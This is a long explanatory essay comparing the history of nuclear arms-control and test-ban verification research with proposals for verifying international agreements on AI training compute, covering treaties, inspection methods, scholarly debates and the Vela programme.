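# Nuclear disarmament verification research as a model for AI verification research

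## What nuclear verification and AI verification each try to check

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, which is called monitoring, and then judging that evidence. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for nuclear verification back to November 1945, when the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly called for enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. The first formal proposal of inspections came in January 1946, when the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". The commission's members argued over where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power and the commission ended its work.

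Laboratories, universities and nongovernmental organisations have since spent more than sixty years studying how to carry out such checks in practice, often long before any treaty called for them. Researchers who want checkable international limits on artificial intelligence now point to that work as a model. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo names the Vela programme, an American effort to detect nuclear tests from a distance, as one inspiration. But nuclear verification covers several activities, which differ greatly in who inspects, what they inspect and how well the checks have worked.

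### Safeguards on civilian material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, uses checks called safeguards to verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The most important material to track is fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear weapon needs. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that obtaining it is the hardest step towards a bomb. It is also rare and radioactive, so inspectors can track it unusually well. Verification is harder because the nuclear power industry uses closely related materials and much the same equipment for civilian purposes.

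Each state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Agency inspectors then visit, count and weigh items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything next time. They typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The visits are timed to expose a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the agency aims for a 90 percent chance of detection. Baker puts the agency's 2022 budget for this work at about $150 million.

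For decades, the weak point was that a state's declaration could be correct but incomplete. Iraq came close to a weapon in the early 1990s by using secret facilities while inspectors concentrated on the declared ones. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors access to places beyond those declared, though many states had still not accepted one when Baker wrote. If the agency cannot confirm that a state is complying, it can report the case to the United Nations Security Council, and governments then decide how to respond.

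### Limits between rival states

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay written with James McKeon, the nuclear analyst Panda (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work inside states from verification between states, and observes that writers on AI often conflate the two. The distinction matters because the two arrangements give different parties the right to inspect. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, checked each other's missiles rather than relying on a standing agency.

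The United States and the Soviet Union began by checking the missile silos, submarines and bombers that satellites can see. Their first treaties relied only on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites, radar and other tools that a state operates itself. From 1987 the two sides also exchanged lists of their weapons, sent inspectors to compare each base with its entry on the list, and examined missiles due for destruction. At three missile assembly plants they stationed teams of 30 people who lived nearby and inspected any departing object large enough to hold a banned missile. Some of these visits used managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, such as shrouded equipment or escorted routes, that protect the inspected party's secrets.

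Missiles were a natural thing to count because they are big and because, as Mayhew and colleagues explain, negotiators feared a surprise first strike, which could not use warheads in storage. The treaties therefore counted warheads indirectly, with agreed rules for how many to attribute to each missile or bomber.

Verifying a test ban means detecting an event, a nuclear explosion, which sends waves through rock, water or air and may release radioactive particles. A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations now monitors for these signs. An international organisation runs the network and shares the data with the states that have signed the test ban, so a government with no satellites of its own can still judge the evidence.

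The main treaties are these:

| Treaty | Dates | What it restricts | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | In force 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | In force 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to further states | IAEA safeguards |
| SALT I interim agreement; Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Signed 1972 | Missile launchers; missile defences | National technical means |
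| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1974, in force 1990 | Underground tests above a set explosive yield | Mainly seismic sensors |
| SALT II | Signed 1979, never ratified | Missile launchers and bombers | National technical means |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Signed 1987, ended 2019 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection, plant monitoring, national technical means |
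| START I | Signed 1991, in force 1994, expired 2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads under counting rules | Data exchange, on-site inspection, plant monitoring, national technical means |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Opened 1996, not in force | All nuclear tests | Sensor network; on-site inspection only after entry into force |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | Signed 2002, superseded by New START | 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads | None of its own; relied on START I |
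| New START | Signed 2010, expired February 2026 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and their missiles and bombers | Data exchange, on-site inspection, national technical means |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | In force 2021 | All nuclear weapons of its members | Largely left to later negotiation |

None of these treaties has required a state to let inspectors confirm that an object is a genuine warhead or follow a warhead through dismantlement. START I and New START came closest, by letting inspectors check how many warheads were on a particular missile. The Prohibition Treaty provides for the verified elimination of arsenals, but its members have not yet named the authority that would verify it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

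New START also shows how fragile even the established methods are. It provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and two data exchanges, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Russia suspended its part in the checks in February 2023, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, so the treaty ran without inspections for its last three years. It expired on 5 February 2026. The United States never answered a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The offer was for one year and did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

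Nothing has replaced the treaty. The United States now wants China included, but China has never been party to an agreement limiting strategic nuclear arms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) finds no arms control negotiations under way in any format.

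### Why dismantlement is the hardest to check

Nuclear disarmament verification means checking that a state has taken its warheads apart and can account for the material inside them. The party whose weapons or sites are checked is called the host. The inspector, who does the checking, might be a rival nuclear power, a state without nuclear weapons or an international body.

Warheads are harder to verify than missiles, partly because they are much smaller and satellites are little help in finding them indoors. Inspectors therefore have to enter buildings that are more sensitive than those they visited for missiles, and get closer to what is inside them. They are then shown a closed container and have only the host's word for what it holds. A host that wanted to cheat could present a dummy, dismantle it under supervision and keep the real weapon somewhere else.

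With free access to the object, the inspector could settle the matter fairly easily. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit neutrons and gamma rays that can be detected from a few metres away. But the other parts of the warhead alter the radiation as it passes through them, so a good enough reading can reveal how the weapon is built. No nuclear-armed state will allow that. If the inspector comes from a state without nuclear weapons, a leak could also breach the NPT, which exists to stop the spread of this kind of knowledge. A cruder reading is safer for the host but easier to fool with another radioactive source. A more detailed measurement therefore gives the inspector more confidence but puts the host's secrets at greater risk, a conflict that did not arise when inspectors measured missiles with a tape measure.

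The tension grows as arsenals shrink. Mayhew and colleagues compare a 10 percent error in a stockpile of 4,000 warheads with the same error in a stockpile of 100. At a declared stockpile of zero, even one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences, so the last stages of disarmament would need the most intrusive checks.

Most of the field's specialised terms name ways of easing this conflict. An attribute measurement tests whether an object has agreed properties, such as plutonium above a set mass. A template measurement tests whether an object gives the same signature as a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. With either measurement, an information barrier, which combines hardware and procedures, can take the secret reading and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Zero-knowledge measurement is a newer attempt to show that two objects match without revealing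 anything else about them.

This kind of equipment also raises a dispute over who can trust it. Authentication assures the inspector that the device gives true readings. Certification assures the host that it is safe to use near a warhead and leaks no secrets. Even a sound measurement proves little about the container that later arrives in the dismantlement hall unless there is a chain of custody, meaning seals, tags and surveillance which show that nobody swapped the item in between. Mayhew and colleagues judge some of the measuring systems "somewhat mature", but no treaty has used any of them.

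### What AI verification would check

AI verification means checking claims about how companies or governments train and run AI systems, especially claims that one state makes to another. The AI models in question are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, normally without changing the weights. The weights are stored as a file, and developers guard it closely because anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it.

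Both activities use compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres, large buildings with heavy supplies of electricity and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts work as large-scale if it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and notes that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands in early 2025. Verification researchers focus on chips for much the same reason that the IAEA focused on fissile material. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that checkable controls are easier to place on a physical asset than on data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI.

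An agreement might therefore set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to account for all compute above that threshold. AI researchers usually call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier, terms from computer security.

Amodo gives three examples of claims that a state might want checked. In plain words they are:

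- This site only runs models and trains none.
- The model running here is the same one that passed the agreed safety tests.
- Training at this site follows the agreed code and data.

Checking the first claim would let states halt the training of more powerful models while existing ones stayed in use. One way to check it relies on how much data the chips send. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the external connections of a group of, say, 128 chips so that it can send out answers but cannot usefully join a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the machines but would not need to see the code.

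The second claim is the closest to the warhead problem. A developer could submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one, much as a host could present a dummy warhead, and the inspector isn't allowed to examine the weights directly because they are secret. Scher and Thiergart discuss protected areas on the chips where both sides could confirm that the tested weights and the running weights are identical without exposing them. They doubt that existing chips would withstand attack by a determined state. They also point out that the tests are immature, so an inspector could be certain which model was running and still not know whether it was dangerous.

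For the third claim, researchers rely on recomputation, which means re-running a sample of a data centre's recorded work on trusted chips to check that it was what the operator declared. The operator first has to commit to its records so it cannot rewrite them later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes securing this commitment at the cable that links a data centre to the outside world. A device there would turn all passing traffic into short, time-stamped digital fingerprints, and the operator would later have to produce declared work that matches them. Under the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the inspector's side then examines a random sample of such records in a facility cut off from outside networks. Both sides have to trust the place where the work is re-run, which Scher and Thiergart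 call "a tall order".

All three claims concern sites that the inspector already knows about. Baker and colleagues say the inspector must confirm that declared computing is what the operator says it is, and must also rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. Iraq exploited the gap in nuclear safeguards around undeclared activity, and the methods above do not close that gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that its own proposal to review training runs cannot cover chips in secret data centres.

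Some AI verification could start at once with existing means. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, and interviews or protected channels for whistleblowers need little new technology. Most of the rest needs years of development. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states adopted them that day, but could be after five years of serious effort. By the second half of 2026 Amodo was building a pilot recomputation system on a single rack of chips.

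### No agreement yet requires these checks

No international agreement in force in December 2026 requires a state to let another state or an international body verify how it trains or runs AI models. Existing rules are domestic or regional. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, describes audits by oversight bodies and self-reporting by developers under rules in the European Union, the United States and China. According to the brief, self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

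The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and have reached one understanding about its military use. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if they did, a promise about who makes a decision would be hard to check by inspecting chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026), a joint paper by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, leaves the choice of practical and mutually acceptable arrangements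 to further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

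## Three views on whether the nuclear programmes are a good model

Writers on AI verification draw three lessons from the nuclear record. Some hold that tools come first, because researchers who develop checks early can make it possible for governments to negotiate an agreement that was impossible before. Others hold that the outcome depends on politics, because states accept or refuse inspection for reasons that better instruments do little to change. The rest object to the comparison itself, because they think AI is not the kind of thing that nuclear methods suit. Few of these writers hold only one of these views, and Ankit Panda partly holds all three.

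### Tools come first

The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, puts this view most bluntly, holding that nuclear non-proliferation happened "largely because of technology". On this account, rivals could not trust each other's promises, so they could agree on nothing until engineers had built ways to count warheads and to tell a weapons programme from a power plant. This overstates the history, because the Cold War treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers rather than warheads.

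Baker makes a more careful case, written mainly while he was a contractor to OpenAI's policy research team. He restricts it to rules on training runs that need very large numbers of specialised chips, and to checks that use mechanisms built into those chips, such as an activity log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. He then reviews the history of nuclear negotiations to find what worried states about verification. Of the eleven pressures he finds, he expects three kinds to weigh most on an AI treaty: fears for secrets and security, direct costs, and the lack of precedent and legal authority. For each, he asks whether states ever adopted a nuclear verification system despite an equal or greater difficulty, and whether that system worked.

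An AI treaty might require governments to give up some secrecy by disclosing where their data centres are. Nearly all states already tell the IAEA where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. States have also let inspectors get close to things they wanted to hide. Under New START, the host country opened the front end of a missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their technical characteristics.

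Baker roughly estimates that the cost of inspecting data centres would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The estimate assumes that consumer chips cannot be used to evade the rules, and it excludes the cost of making and running the chip mechanisms.

He points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to all of a state's declared facilities during the 1960s, and started looking seriously for undeclared ones only in the 1990s. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher.

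Baker argues that the comparison holds only if two preparations come first. Researchers must develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets. Governments must also set up a limited verification system early, with powers flexible enough to close its gaps quickly when the political will arises. Baker calls these "tall orders", but argues that with both in place, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be reduced to ones that states have managed before.

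The history of safeguards gives him some support. One explanation experts give for why the original system was so poor at finding secret facilities is that negotiators knew of no good method for finding them. Other explanations are that negotiators assumed national intelligence agencies would do the job, and that they thought far-reaching inspections were politically unacceptable. But the response to the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 fits the political view at least as well, because the shock changed what governments would support. The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work, and it began using that power.

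Baker's evidence has further limits. He reports that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, but he concedes that neither superpower seems to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more weapons than the treaties allowed. More importantly, he compares AI with nuclear agreements that states did reach. These agreements show that governments will accept intrusive checks when they want a treaty, but not that having the checks made them want one. Baker expressly leaves the other reasons why negotiations fail outside his study.

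The engineers at Amodo think early work should give governments options they would not otherwise have. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo wants many teams to build complete designs, each around a specific claim, so that governments have more than one plan to choose from. It calls this goal "radical optionality". Its models are Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

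Amodo builds this equipment, so it has a stake in the argument. It also admits that some tools can check only one claim, and that the engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most. Tools built before the politics are settled may check the wrong claims.

Another common example is the permanent monitoring of missile plants. *If you can't trust, then verify* argues that American inspectors kept a treaty going without trust by spending two decades outside a Russian factory. This is good evidence that verification can sustain an agreement. But the inspectors arrived after the two governments had signed, so the example is little help in explaining why they signed.

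### Politics decides

An arms race costs both sides money and can leave neither better off, yet states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because access that reassures the inspector also exposes the host. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman reject the explanation that each side fears the other will cheat, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors see enough.

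They set this out in a mathematical model of two states. The host may try to arm in secret. Each attempt costs it *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the inspector still notices it with probability *τ*, which rises with the access the host allows. A successful attempt always becomes known, so cheating comes to light with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). If the host has a 10 percent chance of success and the inspector a 50 percent chance of noticing a failure, for example, the total is 55 percent. The host will not cheat covertly as long as

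*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the value the two sides save by having a deal, which the inspector can use to reward the host for complying. *G* is how much better off the host would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *δ* discounts future payoffs. The left side is what the host can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain, minus the cost of the attempt. The inequality therefore sets a minimum level of access.

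The more the inspector learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some maximum it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides in the model would always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

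They test the theory on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it had weapons to hide.

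Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The Cold War cases give more reason to think that better verification technology helps. Talks on a weapons freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, and Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that had become available in the meantime. In the first round of INF negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. In the second round it asked for access to only one production plant, and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was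 of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman say that better sensing, trusted third-party inspectors and more open societies should all make arms control easier.

Their theory therefore implies that verification researchers can help by finding checks that reveal more about compliance and less about everything else. It also shows the limits of that work, because verification technology did not bring about the change of mind that led the Soviet Union to accept inspections. Soviet political leaders dropped their opposition largely because they decided that the military was protecting its own excess and incompetence, and that inspections would do little harm to Soviet power.

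Supporters of early technical work reply that computers may offer a better way out of the dilemma than nuclear inspectors had. An article in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. The article considers this a great improvement on sending people to examine nuclear weapons systems. It could be for declared computing, but looking for hidden chips would still require intelligence gathering or wider access, and wider access would raise the same dilemma.

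Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects the dilemma to be worse for AI because attempts to fix one part of it can aggravate another. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more cheating but also let the inspector infer more secrets. If a host releases less information to protect itself, it leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand still more access.

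Daley's historical example is the test-ban talks of early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could live with. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests out. (A believer in tools would answer that better seismology would have left less doubt to argue about.)

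Daley's deeper objection is about motive. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare, and allow monitoring of, any training run above a set amount of compute. Both might value warning of the other's runs if each expected the race to continue and neither thought a small lead would last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to join. Verification, he writes, "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He therefore calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholarship helps to work out what a check would reveal and to whom, but some nuclear treaties rested partly on the parties accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which may have no equivalent in AI.

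Daley goes further than Coe and Vaynman on this point. Coe and Vaynman's model treats arming as a cost, so avoiding it always brings some gain. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the model leaves out limits that also sacrifice civilian benefits, such as a ban on all motor vehicles to prevent tanks from being built. A cap on AI training could be such a limit, so their result that a harmless inspection system always leads to a deal doesn't carry over to it.

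Other writers doubt that verification should be the starting point. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the technical problems deserve attention but holds that other questions come before how to make an agreement enforceable. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. The same reasoning would have ruled out arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, which also had opposing aims but signed treaties that both mostly observed.

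Panda and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, hold parts of both views. They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international, and expect the same for AI. They warn that even the best technical work may fail to produce a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions. Yet they urge researchers to do that work now, even if a political opening looks unlikely, and propose an "expert verification exchange". If openings come rarely and with little notice, a research team that waits for one will start too late.

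### AI is the wrong kind of object

Panda also criticises the wider analogy, and wrote an essay about its troubles in *Foreign Affairs* with the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss why AI's leading figures so often compare their technology with nuclear weapons, and what can be learned from eight decades of nuclear governance about something so different. They argue that, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent task is to govern AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. But in his essay with McKeon, Panda calls verification one of the places where the "otherwise troubled" analogy is a useful guide.

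Much of the criticism is instead about proposals to copy nuclear institutions, such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres's proposal for an AI equivalent of the IAEA (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, used throughout the economy, and calls it "conceptually flawed" to build AI policy around the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies misdirect AI policy. These critics may be right about the institutions, but a government could decide against an IAEA for AI and still learn from how earlier governments researched verification.

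*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) challenges the nuclear model more directly. Fujimoto and Benz both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. They start from the view that nuclear checks all let trained experts independently validate a physical measurement against an objective standard. Their example is two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though the INF Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their warheads.

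They argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal components produce its behaviour, but it is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

That is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous models. It matters less for one that limits training compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure the traffic between them. Nuclear negotiators also settled for limits on things they could observe, counting missiles even though they feared the warheads. It is still unclear whether compute is as good a proxy for a model's danger as missile counts were for warheads.

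Fujimoto and Benz still make the nuclear record their main point of reference, partly because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers developing verifiable arrangements when the stakes were high. Their proposals include a system for tracking the compute each country uses for military AI, which Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares to tracking nuclear material.

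Baker is optimistic but accepts part of their objection. He finds no obvious nuclear precedent for checks that work through software and computer hardware. He uses the nuclear record mainly as evidence of how much inspection states will tolerate, and AI researchers would have to invent most of the instruments themselves.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, offers the fullest reply to the critics. Hatz, who works at a centre for nuclear disarmament research at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The central finding is that writers use the analogy in at least three ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike:

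- They borrow concepts. "Mutual assured AI malfunction", for instance, adapts nuclear deterrence to a world in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.
- They learn what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead could expect a similar reception.
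- They widen the range of proposals that people will take seriously, since governments once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

Hatz argues that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI make the comparison instructive for the second use. Researchers can learn from discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and this has already led some to focus on chips instead of software, which is hard to monitor. Hatz also presents Baker's study as a counterpoint to writers who doubt that anyone could verify AI as robustly as nuclear weapons.

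The reply is effective against the claim that dissimilar things can't be compared. It is weaker as evidence that the comparison leads to good advice, because Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and such works will tend to find the history useful. The review also doesn't treat the organisation of verification research as a separate subject. Its four categories cover the early control of new technologies, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

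### Where the views part

If research brought treaties about, scientists should have improved verification methods before governments agreed, and the improvements should have changed what negotiators would accept. If politics decided the outcome, treaties should have followed changes in what leaders wanted and used whatever methods were available. A single case seldom shows which explanation is right. During the INF talks, the Americans devised a less revealing way to inspect at about the same time as Soviet leaders stopped believing their own military's objections. SALT I raises another difficulty, because the satellites that made it possible came from intelligence programmes, not verification research.

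A programme that produced no treaty might still have yielded usable methods. Amodo's case for optionality depends on this, since it involves paying for equipment that governments may not want for years. Warhead confirmation is the hardest test of this idea. The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty only distinguished one type of missile from another. Researchers have also built instruments to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, but no treaty has used them. This could be because the political conditions were never right or because the instruments never satisfied both sides.

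A funder can learn less from these views about which form of organisation worked. Amodo cites Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment together, but the two were very different. In Vela, one government paid for research that it could use without anyone else's cooperation. The Joint Verification Experiment required two rival governments to admit each other's scientists to their nuclear test sites. Laboratories, universities and nongovernmental organisations have since tried other arrangements, with and without government money.

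Whether nuclear verification research transfers to AI may depend on which part is borrowed. A neutron detector has no use in a data centre, but a procedure that lets host and inspector build and test a device together might be useful there. Baker expects states' tolerance for inspection to carry over if the preparations are good enough. Daley would keep the methods of analysis but doubts that the strategic bargain also transfers. Fujimoto and Benz want to borrow from the diplomacy and look to AI researchers for the missing measurements.

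## Test-ban research before the treaties, 1958 to 1996

The nuclear test ban is the best example of why verification research should start early. In 1958, scientists met to work out how to verify a ban before diplomats began negotiating one. The United States then paid for decades of research, and the treaty that opened for signature in 1996 adopted a monitoring network that scientists had already tried out. But the treaty came almost forty years after that first meeting, and for most of that time the lack of a good verification method was not the main obstacle.

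### The 1958 Conference of Experts

Nuclear explosions in the air or under water are fairly easy to recognise from a distance by their sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. In September 1957 the United States showed that testing underground could prevent this. Its Rainier test in Nevada, with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons), was the first to keep all its radioactive products underground. Such a test still shakes the ground, but about ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size. In *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, Lay told the American National Security Council that the US monitoring system was almost certain to detect an underground explosion of 10 kilotons but could not identify it as nuclear.

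In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study the problem. Khrushchev at first refused, saying that a test ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but he agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the two sides disagreed about its purpose. Soviet leaders regarded the technical talks as a formality on the way to a treaty and sent a senior diplomat. The Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible and sent scientists, with three junior diplomats to observe.

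The experts accepted only one way of telling a test from an earthquake, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, the P-wave, should move the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move down.

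The size of the network depended on how small a test it had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests. Western experts replied with an early form of the authentication problem, that anyone could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at such a station.

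William Penney, the head of the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The conference recommended this system, and formal negotiations opened on 31 October.

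The agreement on the monitoring network rested on evidence from a single underground nuclear explosion, and further research soon undermined it. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new tests in Nevada showed the network's threshold to be about 20 kilotons rather than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test. (By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.) Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that a state could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off its bomb in a large underground cavity. Later experiments pointed to a smaller reduction, and the cavities proved hard to build.

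Soviet scientists rejected the new Nevada data because the instruments differed from those the conference had specified, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was inventing ways to cheat. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) finds that the scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. At the end of 1959, a second group of experts could not agree on a joint statement, and each delegation attached its own. Early research made agreement harder because it raised new doubts faster than it produced ways to resolve them.

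### The Vela programme

The United States responded with the Vela programme, which the Defense Department started in September 1959 and funded through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now called DARPA. In March of that year, a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, and another $12 million in each of two years on experimental explosions. Until then, American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

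The Vela programme had three branches. Vela Uniform dealt with underground tests, Vela Sierra with ground-based detection of explosions high in the atmosphere and in space, and Vela Hotel with satellite detection of the same explosions. The first satellites went up in October 1963, about a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force. No single American institution had the breadth to run Vela Uniform, so ARPA used several agents to manage about forty major contracts.

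Spending on seismology had reached $202 million by 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). ARPA's yearly seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982. Until 1983, ARPA gave universities about $6 million a year.

Much of the early money bought equipment that any seismologist could use. Before Vela, seismologists recorded on paper with different instruments, and the records seldom left the institution that made them. The programme's World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network gave identical instruments to about 120 stations, most of them outside the United States. According to *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020), none was in the Eastern Bloc, China or France. The stations' continuous earthquake records helped geologists establish in the 1960s that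 the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. Richards and Zavales credit the wider effort with turning seismology into a modern quantitative science.

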